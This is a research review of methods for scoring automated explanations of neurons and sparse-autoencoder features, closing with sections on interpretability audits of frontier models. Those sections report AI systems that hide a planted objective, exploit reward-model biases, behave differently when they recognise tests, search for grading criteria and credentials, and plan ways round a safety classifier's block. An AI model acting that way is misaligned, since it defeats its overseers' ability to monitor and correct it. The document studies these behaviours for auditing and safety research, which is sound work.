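Embedding and surprisal scores have the highest correlation with each other in the table, 0.79, but the lowest correlations with human ratings. A researcher who had only those two scores might have taken their agreement as confirmation that both measured the quality of explanations. The human ratings may favor scores that depend on tokens, because the four-point scale ran from an explanation unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. Fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection is also uncertain, since with 81 explanations each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07.

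Individual disagreements can be more informative than the averages. An explanation about URLs that contain query parameters scores 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because it is easy to recognize a marked URL but hard to predict which pieces of it activate the feature. Another feature is active on phrases such as "is needed". Its explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scores 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The explanation fits the marked words, but nearly every text contains a verb of that kind, so it doesn't distinguish the texts that activate the feature. A third explanation, about words for movement or progression, scores 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating texts involve motion, but the simulator picked "waited" in a sentence where the feature was active on "to close down".

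The correlation of −0.1 that Huang and colleagues found between simulation scores and F1 is harder to use, because it covers only explanations that scored at least 0.8. If the full set of neurons had a correlation of $r$, and the selected neurons' simulation scores had only a fraction $u$ of the full spread, the expected correlation among the selected neurons would be

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

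With a correlation of 0.6 overall and a quarter of the spread among the best explanations, the expected correlation among them is 0.18. The observed −0.1 is lower, which counts somewhat against using the simulation score to choose among the best explanations. It is only weak evidence of how well the score separates good explanations from bad ones across all neurons.

### The cost and noise of human ratings

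Human ratings are a useful comparison only if raters are consistent with each other, as experts can be. In *From Input to Output*, two interpretability researchers independently rated explanations of 40 SAE features on a five-point scale, without seeing the automated scores. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.87 and were within one point of each other for 92.5 percent of the features. Agreement was easier than it would be for typical features because the sample deliberately included low, middle and high scores.

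Experts can't label thousands of inputs, so Oikarinen and colleagues studied paid crowd workers, who marked which images contained the concept in an explanation. On clear concepts such as "lizard", the workers were still wrong 13 percent of the time.

When workers mislabel 13 percent of images, a correct explanation of a rare concept can look worthless. Suppose an explanation is exactly right and its concept appears in one of every 1,000 images. Out of 50,000 images, a worker will correctly mark about 44 of the 50 that show the concept and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The correlation between the worker's labels and the truth is then only about 0.07. A majority vote of three workers raises it only to about 0.14.

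The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings. If they assume that 1 percent of images show the concept, one "yes" raises the probability for that image to only 6 percent. Two raise it to 31 percent and three to 75 percent. Replacing the fixed 1 percent with an estimate from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, gave the same accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings. Together with their method for choosing which images to show, this lowered the estimated cost of a study of 1,000 explanations from $108,000 to $720.

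The study compared five methods of explaining neurons in two image models. The best was a version of *Linear Explanations* that uses SigLIP to find concepts. The study also used SigLIP to help choose the images, to estimate how likely each concept was to be present before the workers' answers came in, and to produce the automated scores that determined which five methods were included. The choice of images shouldn't bias the result, because the calculation corrects for it. The estimates are a bigger concern because they widened the winning method's lead. When the estimate was fixed at 1 percent, that method led the runner-up by 0.02 on one model and 0.03 on the other, about the size of the statistical uncertainty. With SigLIP's estimates, it led by 0.03 and 0.05.

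Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that automated SigLIP scores are reliable because people ranked the methods in the same order, but this was true for only one of the two image models. For the other, a method that came fourth in the automated ranking came second in the human ranking when the calculation left out SigLIP's estimates. The agreement is still fairly good, but human ratings combined with SigLIP's estimates can't provide an independent check on SigLIP.

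### Models that have learned nothing

Researchers can also test discriminant validity by comparing cases. If high scores mean that an SAE has found something a model learned, scores should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, training SAEs on five versions of each.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
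|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Initial | They used the weights from before training began |
| Randomized | They replaced every weight with a random number, keeping each weight matrix's mean and variance |
| Randomized except embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent tokens |
| Control | They kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector |

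In the control, the model can't tell which tokens it is reading, so its activity should have nothing to do with the text.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and graded the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. Detection gave a similar result. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and this difference narrowed as models grew. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change the pattern. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on a one-layer model had found a clear difference between trained and random weights.

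The hints that Chen found in fuzzing items probably don't explain the overlap. If the grader had relied on those hints, the control should have scored well too, because the same software would have built the control's test items.

The SAEs did find different kinds of features. For each one, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its activation that fell on each distinct token $t$ in its top texts, and then the entropy

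$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Entropy is 0 if the feature is active on only one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more of them. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random models, where features typically responded to one word, such as "papers", "small" or "Stark". A feature from layer 20 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model is active on the beginnings of surnames such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and has high entropy and a fuzzing score of 0.90. Features that combine a broad pattern with a good score appeared only in trained models, but the average score doesn't reveal them because it also includes the single-word features.

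### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. They worked mainly with one layer of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs of 73,728 features. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they let each direction move only within a limited distance of its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the encoder's directions instead, so training could change only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature became active.

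GPT-4o mini explained 200 features from each SAE and judged 100 texts per feature, half of which activated the feature. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the SAE with limited decoder movement. Only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 when the encoder was random.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics aren't enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. For explanation scores, the comparison between 0.90 and 0.88 is weaker evidence than it looks. An explanation score depends on a feature's activations, which the encoder produces, and the encoder trained freely in the version that scored 0.88. That result shows that explanations can be accurate when the decoder has barely changed, which is expected because the score never uses the decoder. Randomizing the encoder is the fairer test, and the score did change in that case.

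The decoder could also learn a great deal despite the limit on its directions, even without matching any concept exactly. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The researchers calculate that a direction chosen in advance has practically no chance of being that close to any starting point. But because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a decoder direction can meet the limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

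The abstract also reports that the random baselines match ordinary SAEs on two other tests. One measures how well a single feature sorts texts by properties such as sentiment (0.69 for the baseline, 0.72 for ordinary SAEs). The other measures how well swapping features edits one fact without changing others (0.73 for the baseline, 0.72 for ordinary SAEs). The two baseline scores come from different baselines. The SAE with fixed decoder directions scored 0.69 on sorting but only 0.55 on editing, while the one with limited movement scored 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on sorting. Over all models and settings, ordinary SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sorting and 20 of 30 on editing. "Match" therefore overstates the result, though the differences are often small, which supports the researchers' demand for baselines.

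Paulo and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test, using an untrained SAE. Its median scores were barely above the 0.51 that random explanations received. The table lists the experiments together, but scores in different rows are not comparable because the studies used different tests.

| What was random | What was trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole SAE (Paulo and colleagues) | The language model | Median fuzzing of 0.55, against 0.76 for a trained SAE; detection of 0.54, against 0.74 |
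| The SAE's encoder directions (Korznikov and colleagues) | The language model and the rest of the SAE | About 30 percent of features above 0.7 |
| The starting points of the decoder directions (Korznikov and colleagues) | The language model, the encoder and, within limits, the decoder | Average of 0.88, against 0.90 |
| The language model (Heap and colleagues) | The SAE | Similar fuzzing scores in larger models |
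| The vector for each occurrence of a token (Heap and colleagues) | The language model and the SAE | Close to guessing |

### Whether random networks carry real structure

One reply to Heap and colleagues, which they raise themselves, is that a random network isn't empty. It receives real text, and the structure of that text can survive random weights. Suppose the activity entering a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of many concepts, nearly all of them zero, and each column of $D$ is one concept's direction. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

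$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths in $z$ are the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover them. Real networks also apply functions that aren't simple multiplications. In experiments with small artificial networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can even make activity look sparser than the input. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

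The control supports this reply. It used a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, which left no stable structure in the input to preserve, and the scores dropped nearly to chance. So the scores distinguish activity that follows the text from activity that doesn't. If a feature of an SAE on a random network is active on "small" and its explanation mentions words for size, the explanation is roughly right and should get a decent score.

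The reply works if the construct is predictive accuracy. It doesn't help researchers who use average scores as evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned, because a random network, which has learned nothing, can score about as well as a trained one. It also doesn't help an auditor, because a random network may have a feature that is active on the word "lie", with an accurate explanation and a high score, even though the network doesn't represent the concept of lying.

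Heap and colleagues recommend routinely reporting scores for a randomized model, along with a measure of how abstract the features are. Another useful baseline would be a list of each token's average activation, computed on separate texts. For the feature that is active on "small", the list would predict activations as well as any explanation could. For the feature that is active on surnames, an explanation should do better than the list whenever a text contains a name that isn't on the list. The difference in scores would show how much an explanation captures beyond the identity of single tokens.

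## Scores compared with known answers and with causal effects

Scores from simulation, detection and fuzzing could agree with one another and all be wrong in the same way. To find out, researchers have to compare the scores with something else. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts a separately measured outcome that matters. An aptitude test for pilots has criterion validity if people with high scores are more likely to pass flight training.

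An explanation score could predict whether the explanation is correct, which researchers can check on units whose function they already know. It could also predict what happens to the model's output when someone changes the unit.

### Units with a built-in function

For their 2023 project, Bills and colleagues wrote "neuron puzzles", made-up activation patterns with known correct explanations. Lee and colleagues gave all 19 puzzles to GPT-4 and used an embedding model to measure how similar its answers were to the correct ones. The average similarity was 0.856 with OpenAI's prompt and 0.866 with the best new prompt. With so few puzzles, this difference is too small to be sure that the new prompt is better.

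This similarity measure gives high values to almost any two explanations of the same unit. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations of random GPT-2 neurons had a similarity of 0.82, although most of those neurons had no good explanation. A similarity of 0.86 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 solved most of the puzzles.

A method called SASC did better on an easier kind of unit. According to Atkinson and Feucht, its developers built artificial units whose response to a text depends on how close the text's meaning is to a phrase such as "contains sarcasm". SASC recovered 88 percent of the phrases, and about 67 percent when the developers added a lot of noise or restricted the texts it could use. Atkinson and Feucht suspect these figures are too high, because the texts came from the same dataset as the phrases.

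*FIND* (2023) is a larger benchmark, made of functions that an explainer has to describe. Some return a number for how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport. Others apply a factual relation, such as country to capital, and may return "undefined" for one group of inputs, such as countries in Asia. Still others transform numbers or strings of characters.

To grade a description, an evaluator model picks which of three examples of inputs and outputs matches it. Only one example comes from the function described, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table shows success rates for explainers that received ten fixed inputs (two of them relevant to the function), ran their own experiments, or did both.

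| Explainer | Concepts: fixed inputs | Concepts: experiments | Concepts: both | Relations: fixed inputs | Relations: experiments | Relations: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Without starting examples, the explainers tended to try simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to *The New York Times*. They also missed small "undefined" regions and did worse on complicated functions. In one case, GPT-4 tested a function that drops steeply between 5 and 8 and received outputs that showed the drop, but reported that it happened between −6 and 0.

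These explainers date from 2023, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the benchmark also shows how much a success rate depends on the test. The evaluator matched GPT-4's descriptions of string functions to the right example 82 percent of the time. When GPT-4 had to write code that reproduced the same functions exactly, it succeeded 23 percent of the time. A description can be good enough to distinguish a function from two random alternatives and still get details wrong. GPT-4 described the function that responds to road transport as "ground transportation vehicles", although the function had returned only 0.13 for "train".

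### Image classifiers as an answer key

*FIND* tests explainers. To test a score instead, researchers check whether it ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones. The output units of an image classifier are convenient for this because training gives each one a label, such as "coffee mug".

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) tested a score that uses an image generator. The generator creates images from the explanation, and the score is the AUC, which is the probability that one of these images activates the unit more than a random natural image does. For 50 output units in each of four classifiers, the correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average and random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

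That is a clear pass, but telling "coffee mug" from "submarine" is easy. In the earlier example, a unit responds to all pets. If the explanation is "dog", every picture of a dog activates the unit, and the AUC is close to 1 even though the explanation leaves out cats. If the explanation is "animal" and half the animal pictures show pets, the AUC is about 0.75. The score therefore drops when an explanation is too broad but not when it is too narrow, and random labels can't reveal this. The missing-labels test by Oikarinen and colleagues would reveal it, because it checks whether a score drops when an explanation becomes too narrow.

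Kopf and colleagues then scored explanations of hidden units, whose functions nobody knows. On units near the end of six networks, two explanation methods averaged between 0.73 and 0.96. A third, MILAN, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, not much better than guessing. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers. MILAN often produced explanations such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for an image generator to draw, so some of its low scores may be due to the generator.

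Tests with known answers are most useful for finding faulty scores. If a score can't pick out the right label for a coffee mug unit, nobody should trust it on a hidden unit. Passing is weaker evidence that a score works on hidden units, because people chose the functions of the test units and could already put them into words, whereas a hidden unit may respond to several unrelated things or to something nobody has a word for. A more realistic benchmark would include units with two unrelated meanings of different strengths and units with no simple pattern. Every explanation of a unit with no simple pattern should get a low score.

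### The ablation score

A unit's effect on the output gives researchers a criterion even when they don't know its function. Bills and colleagues proposed an ablation score, which tests whether simulated activations can take the place of the real ones inside the model. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

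Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token predictions at each position in text $x$. The researchers replace neuron $n$'s activations with the simulated ones, $s(x)$, in the numerator and with the neuron's average activation, $\mu$, in the denominator. AvgJSD is the average over positions of the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

The ablation score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if they change the predictions as much as the average activation does. If the average activation causes a divergence of 0.010 and the simulated activations cause a divergence of 0.004, the score is 0.6.

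OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this score. Some agreement is to be expected. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in activation. If the output were equally sensitive at every token, the ablation score would be about

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - a_i)^2}{\sum_i (\mu - a_i)^2}$$

which equals the square of the correlation when the simulated values are on the right scale. In the earlier example of a neuron that is active on "together" after "get", the explanation "the word 'together'" had a correlation of 0.77 and the more exact explanation had 0.97. By this approximation, their ablation scores would be 0.19 and 0.77. The order is the same, but the ablation score is much harder on the explanation that is too broad.

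The ablation score doesn't measure how much a neuron affects the output. If a second neuron had a hundredth of the effect, its two divergences would be 0.00010 and 0.00004, and its score would also be 0.6. The score also doesn't show whether the explanation describes what the neuron does to the output. The explanation "full stops" could get a perfect ablation score even if nobody knew what later layers use the neuron for.

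### Swapping one year for another

Huang and colleagues tested the stronger claim that the concept named in a neuron's explanation passes from the input to the output through that neuron. They used interchange interventions, which copy an activation from one run of the model into another.

Their illustration uses the prompt "The year after Y is". Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years". The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. Then they run it on "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron set to the recorded value. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year, at least in this task.

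The experiments used similar tasks, such as converting miles to kilometers, changing verbs to the past tense and naming a country's capital. The researchers grouped explanations by concept, and the most common concepts covered about 80,000 GPT-2 XL neurons, or 27 percent of the explanations. For each task, they checked that the model could answer correctly and made 256 pairs of prompts. They then measured interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the swap produced the expected answer.

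They swapped many neurons at once, from 1 to 100 percent of those in a layer or group of layers, and chose them in three ways:

- at random
- by explanation score, starting with the neurons whose explanations named the concept and scored highest
- by token correlation, starting with the neurons that were most active on the concept's tokens and least active on the other tokens in the prompts

Changing neurons picked by explanation score affected the model's answers about as little as changing random ones. The only exception was numbers, where the explanations did better than chance but still far worse than token correlation. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons by token correlation accounted for 80 percent of the whole layer's effect. That is still 1,280 neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

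A defender of the explanations could object that the test is too strict, because it requires neurons to distinguish one year from another, and the explanation "years" doesn't imply that they do. A neuron that is equally active on every year fits this explanation perfectly, but swapping its activation between 2000 and 2023 changes nothing.

This objection would be stronger if token correlation had failed too. That method also picks neurons for being active on the concept in general, yet the neurons it picked did, together, carry the information. More likely, many explanations were wrong about which neurons were active in these prompts, as the same researchers' tests of precision and recall suggest. Token correlation had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts, while the explanations came from a few excerpts of web text. The result is therefore strong evidence against using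 the 2023 scores to find neurons to edit, but it doesn't show that activations on text are useless for that purpose.

### Describing a unit by its output

Researchers who want to know how a unit affects the output can write the explanation from those effects. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. They argue that such features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. To explain which inputs activate a unit, an explainer has to approximate everything the model computes up to that unit, which may be hard if the model is very capable. The unit's effect on the output might still be simple.

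*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual explanations, which are based on text that strongly activates a unit, with two kinds based on the unit's effect on the model's output. VocabProj multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The explainer then receives the 50 tokens the unit promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. TokenChange fixes the unit at a high activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Both methods require much less computation than searching a large corpus for strong activations.

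The researchers tested the explanations of about 12,000 SAE features and neurons in two ways. In the input test, a model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the explanation passes if the first group has the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplify the unit while its model writes text, then repeat this for each of two random units. A judge picks which of the three sets of texts matches the explanation, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

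The usual explanations did better than the output-based ones, VocabProj and TokenChange, on the input test but worse on the output test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the usual explanations passed the input test 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for VocabProj and 74 percent for TokenChange. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the usual explanations passed the output test 49 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for VocabProj and 55 percent for TokenChange. If the judge knew some answers on the output test and guessed the rest, it knew about 24 percent with the usual explanations and 35 percent with VocabProj.

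For the Llama neurons, the researchers also tested the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had selected for their high simulation scores. These descriptions did best on the input test, at 90 percent, but did worse than both output-based methods on the output test. Choosing explanations by simulation score improved what the score measures but did not make up for the missing information about output.

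Combining the two kinds of explanation usually worked best on both tests. For example, one feature is active on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Both facts are needed to see that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual explanation with VocabProj's for 100 features. The two were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 percent VocabProj's explanation named a broader concept, and for 13 percent they had no clear connection. The sample included only explanations that had passed both tests, so agreement is probably lower for features in general.

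The output-based explanations also helped find inputs for "dead" features, which hadn't been active on any text in a large sample. Prompts made from the explanations or their tokens activated 62 percent of the dead features in the main stream and 9 percent of those in the MLP layers, which contain the neurons. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by one token. Such short prompts are unusual and might activate some features whatever the token is, so a comparison with random tokens would be useful.

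Output-based explanations also have limits. They can describe only effects that show up as particular tokens, so they would poorly describe a unit that tracks position in a text. VocabProj also works poorly in early layers, where the unit's activity still has to pass through much of the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy. The test also has the same weakness as the tests with random labels, since the judge compares the unit's texts with those of two random units instead of similar ones.

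### Whether scores predict the effects of steering

Amplifying or suppressing a unit to change what a model does is called steering. Paulo and colleagues designed an intervention score to measure how well an explanation fits the result:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

For each prompt $x$, the model writes one text with steering, $i$, and one without, $g$. A second model then estimates the probability $p$ of the explanation $z$ given each text. If the explanation is twice as probable given the steered text as given the unsteered one, $S$ is about 0.69. Researchers have to compare units at the same steering strength, because strong enough steering can make a model repeat one word, which is very easy to explain.

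According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues found that several input-based scores were negatively correlated with this one. Units whose inputs were easy to describe tended to have effects that were harder to describe. Using detection scores to choose which units to steer could therefore be worse than choosing them at random.

The largest comparison of whole SAEs is more favorable. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They compared each SAE's average detection score with a steering score, in which a judge rates whether the steered text contains the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, which means that in about 65 percent of pairs, the SAE with the higher detection score also had the higher steering score, compared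 with 50 percent expected by chance.

The correlation was 0.54 when about 50 features were active per token and −0.22 when about 520 were. With only 15 SAEs at each level, the negative correlation could easily be chance. The detection score could be of some use for choosing between very sparse SAEs, but probably not between denser ones.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next token. This raised steering scores by about half over the best earlier method of selecting features by output. They report that the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared among the selected features. However, in their outline of the method, they describe comparing interpretability with the *gain* from selecting features. An SAE with a high detection score could have less to gain because it already steered well, so interpretability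 could be uncorrelated with the gain but still positively correlated with the final steering score.

Some studies from 2026 find a closer match between what activates a unit and what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited a driving model's camera images to include a reason to stop, and recorded which SAE features responded. Amplifying those features tended to change braking in the expected direction. The study looked only at the most responsive features and at one simple output, so a match was more likely than it would be for a typical language model feature.

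*ScopeSAE* (2026) picked features that were more active on helpful or on harmful responses, then used them to steer the model. With the paper's own type of SAE, judges preferred the steered response 62.5 percent of the time when "helpful" features were amplified and 35.0 percent when they were suppressed. The pattern reversed for "harmful" features. No other type of SAE gave the expected result in all four cases, so a label based on activations may predict the effect of steering for one SAE but not for another trained on the same model.

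A feature's causal effects also carry information about what activates it. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) obtained explanations of visual features by steering and tested them on generated images. These explanations did much better than explanations from random directions, but worse than those that combined steering with the top images. Researchers have begun to report both input and output scores routinely. *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, evaluates its explanations with an input score and an output score like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

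Predicting a model's behavior is a harder criterion than predicting the result of steering. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for what a test adds to information people already have. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* measured something similar by having Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript of another model's behavior and predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change that behavior. Access to tools that read the other model's activations didn't improve its predictions. Opus could use the tools only five times per prediction, and it may have been able to infer most of what mattered from the transcript alone. Still, an explanation that scores well for accuracy may add nothing for a reader who can see the text.

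### When the causal role doesn't matter

Researchers who produce input-based explanations can reply that interventions test for causal effects, which their explanations were never meant to describe. Bills and colleagues stated in 2023 that their method explained a neuron only as a function of the input text, not its later effects.

The defense is sound when someone uses the unit only as a detector. A researcher who searches a corpus for legal documents needs a unit that is active on them, whether or not the model uses it. The same is true of a monitor that raises an alarm when a unit is active. The right criterion for these uses is accuracy on new texts with known labels. A monitor carries an extra risk, because if the model doesn't rely on the unit, further training could change the unit's activations without changing the model's behavior. Someone would therefore have to test the monitor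 again after each update.

The defense also applies to using explanations to suggest experiments, provided that researchers then run them. A label such as "years" is a reasonable starting point for finding neurons that handle dates, though Huang and colleagues' results suggest that token correlation would be a better one.

A label tested only on when a unit activates is not enough to justify editing, removing or steering that unit, because the results depend on how the unit affects the output. Nor is it enough to explain a particular answer. Suppose a model refuses a request while a unit labeled "medical advice" is active. The label supports the conclusion that the request was about medicine, which anyone could see by reading the request. To conclude that the unit caused the refusal, researchers would have to suppress the unit and check whether the model then answers.

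## Whether the scores can support an audit of a frontier model

Auditors examine a model for traits that could cause harm, such as a hidden objective or a habit of cheating on tasks. They can use the labels on the model's units to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means. They can also cite a label as evidence that the model has a trait or, if they search all the labels and find no mention of the trait, cite that as evidence that the model doesn't have it. A set of labels may be good enough for one of these uses and nearly useless for another.

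### What each use requires

If an auditor uses neuron labels as hypotheses, the labels only have to be right often enough to justify testing them. When a label is wrong, the auditor loses the effort spent on the test.

To find that a trait is present, an auditor needs accurate labels only for the units cited as evidence. Every step in the inference from a score to "this unit represents deception" has to hold for those units, but the labels on other units could all be wrong.

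A finding that a trait is absent depends on all the units the auditor did not flag. The search therefore needs accuracy and also high coverage, meaning it would probably find the trait if the model had it. Coverage can fail in at least four ways. The SAE may have no feature for the trait. The texts given to the explainer may contain nothing that elicits the trait. The explainer may describe a more common meaning of the unit instead. Or the auditor may search for "deception" when the label reads "misleading claims".

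Average explanation scores don't reveal poor coverage. Researchers score only the features that an SAE has, so lacking a feature for deception doesn't lower its average score.

### Ten real units among 110

Suppose a model has 100,000 units, 20 of which matter for some trait. An auditor searches the labels and finds half of the 20, but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the units that don't matter. The search has then flagged 10 units correctly and about 100 wrongly, so only about 9 percent of the flagged units matter for the trait, and it has missed 10 others that do.

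This search classifies 99.89 percent of the units correctly, but a search that flagged nothing would classify 99.98 percent correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a search when the units that matter are so rare.

The search is an excellent source of hypotheses. It leaves the auditor with 110 units to test instead of 100,000, and one in 11 of those 110 is real, compared with one in 5,000 before the search.

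A flag is poor evidence that a unit matters, but further tests can make up for this. Suppose about 10 flagged units matter and 100 don't, and a steering experiment gives a positive result for 90 percent of the units that matter and 5 percent of those that don't. About 9 units that matter and 5 that don't will test positive, so a unit that tests positive has a 64 percent chance of mattering. A positive result on a second test with the same error rates raises this to 97 percent, if the two tests' errors are independent.

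Testing the flagged units can't find the 10 that the search missed. If the search had an independent 50 percent chance of finding each of the 20 units, it would almost never miss them all, and finding one might be enough. But misses can have a common cause. If the explainer was never given a text in which a model deceives a user, all 20 labels could omit deception.

In the worst case, the search either catches the trait or misses it entirely, with a 50 percent chance of each. An auditor who initially thought the model had a 20 percent chance of having the trait, then tested every flag and found nothing real, should lower that estimate only to 11 percent. If the search had a 95 percent chance of catching the trait, the estimate would fall to about 1 percent.

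### A model with a planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested auditing methods on a model that its researchers had given a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues made the model from Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor had to discover that a single motive, exploiting the known errors of reward models, explained all the odd behavior.

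Some interpretability tools helped auditors succeed, but according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., Anthropic, 2026), they did so by leading the auditors to the training data. The paper cites a later experiment in which AI auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with an SAE whose training data left out the fictional study. It raises the concern that SAEs may have mainly been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. A real model's hidden objective might not come from such documents.

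In 2026, they repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and an SAE trained only on general text. The SAE didn't reliably raise the success rate, whether or not the auditor could also search the training data. It had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but the auditors' reports cited no feature for reward-model bias itself. The label "chocolate in recipes" could be accurate and deserve a high simulation score without helping the auditor find the motive.

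### Labeled features in system cards

In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a document reporting safety tests of the new model, included an audit of the model's internal activity. Features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger over training and were active on emails written to tempt the model into blackmail, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The labels suggested that the model was behaving well partly because it recognized tests.

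Anthropic's researchers checked this by suppressing the features. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. In one scenario, it normally refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Still, its rate of concerning behavior never exceeded that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

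The researchers also examined the features without changing them, in 1,000 responses to 100 tempting scenarios. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activations predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance. Suppressing the features therefore affected behavior, but the features explained little of the natural variation in behavior. The suppression experiment also doesn't fully confirm that the features mean what their label says, because a feature for suspicious content might make the model wary of shady requests in general, whether or not it treats them as tests.

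In 2026, Anthropic used SAE features to select Claude Mythos Preview training transcripts for review. The researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline built matched examples with and without each concept, which the researchers used to identify the corresponding features. Matched examples provide a more direct check than a simulation score because they test whether a feature separates known cases. The pipeline then flagged any transcript in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 percent of a reference set.

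Most of the remaining work was discarding irrelevant flags. A Claude-based program grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They then read the most concerning transcripts. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria used to grade its work. The label helped people find the transcript, which provided the evidence of what the model did.

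The features were less informative about motives. In one session, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, but a second tool, which translates internal activity into text, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention of a check but did not show that the model represented it as wrong.

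The steering results were also hard to interpret. In a session where the model searched for login credentials, suppressing a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" made it do the task by ordinary means. Strongly amplifying the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehavior and stronger amplification reduced it, so an auditor who tried only one strength could misjudge the feature's role. The effects of features often changed during later training, so a check on an early version of a model may not hold for the final one.

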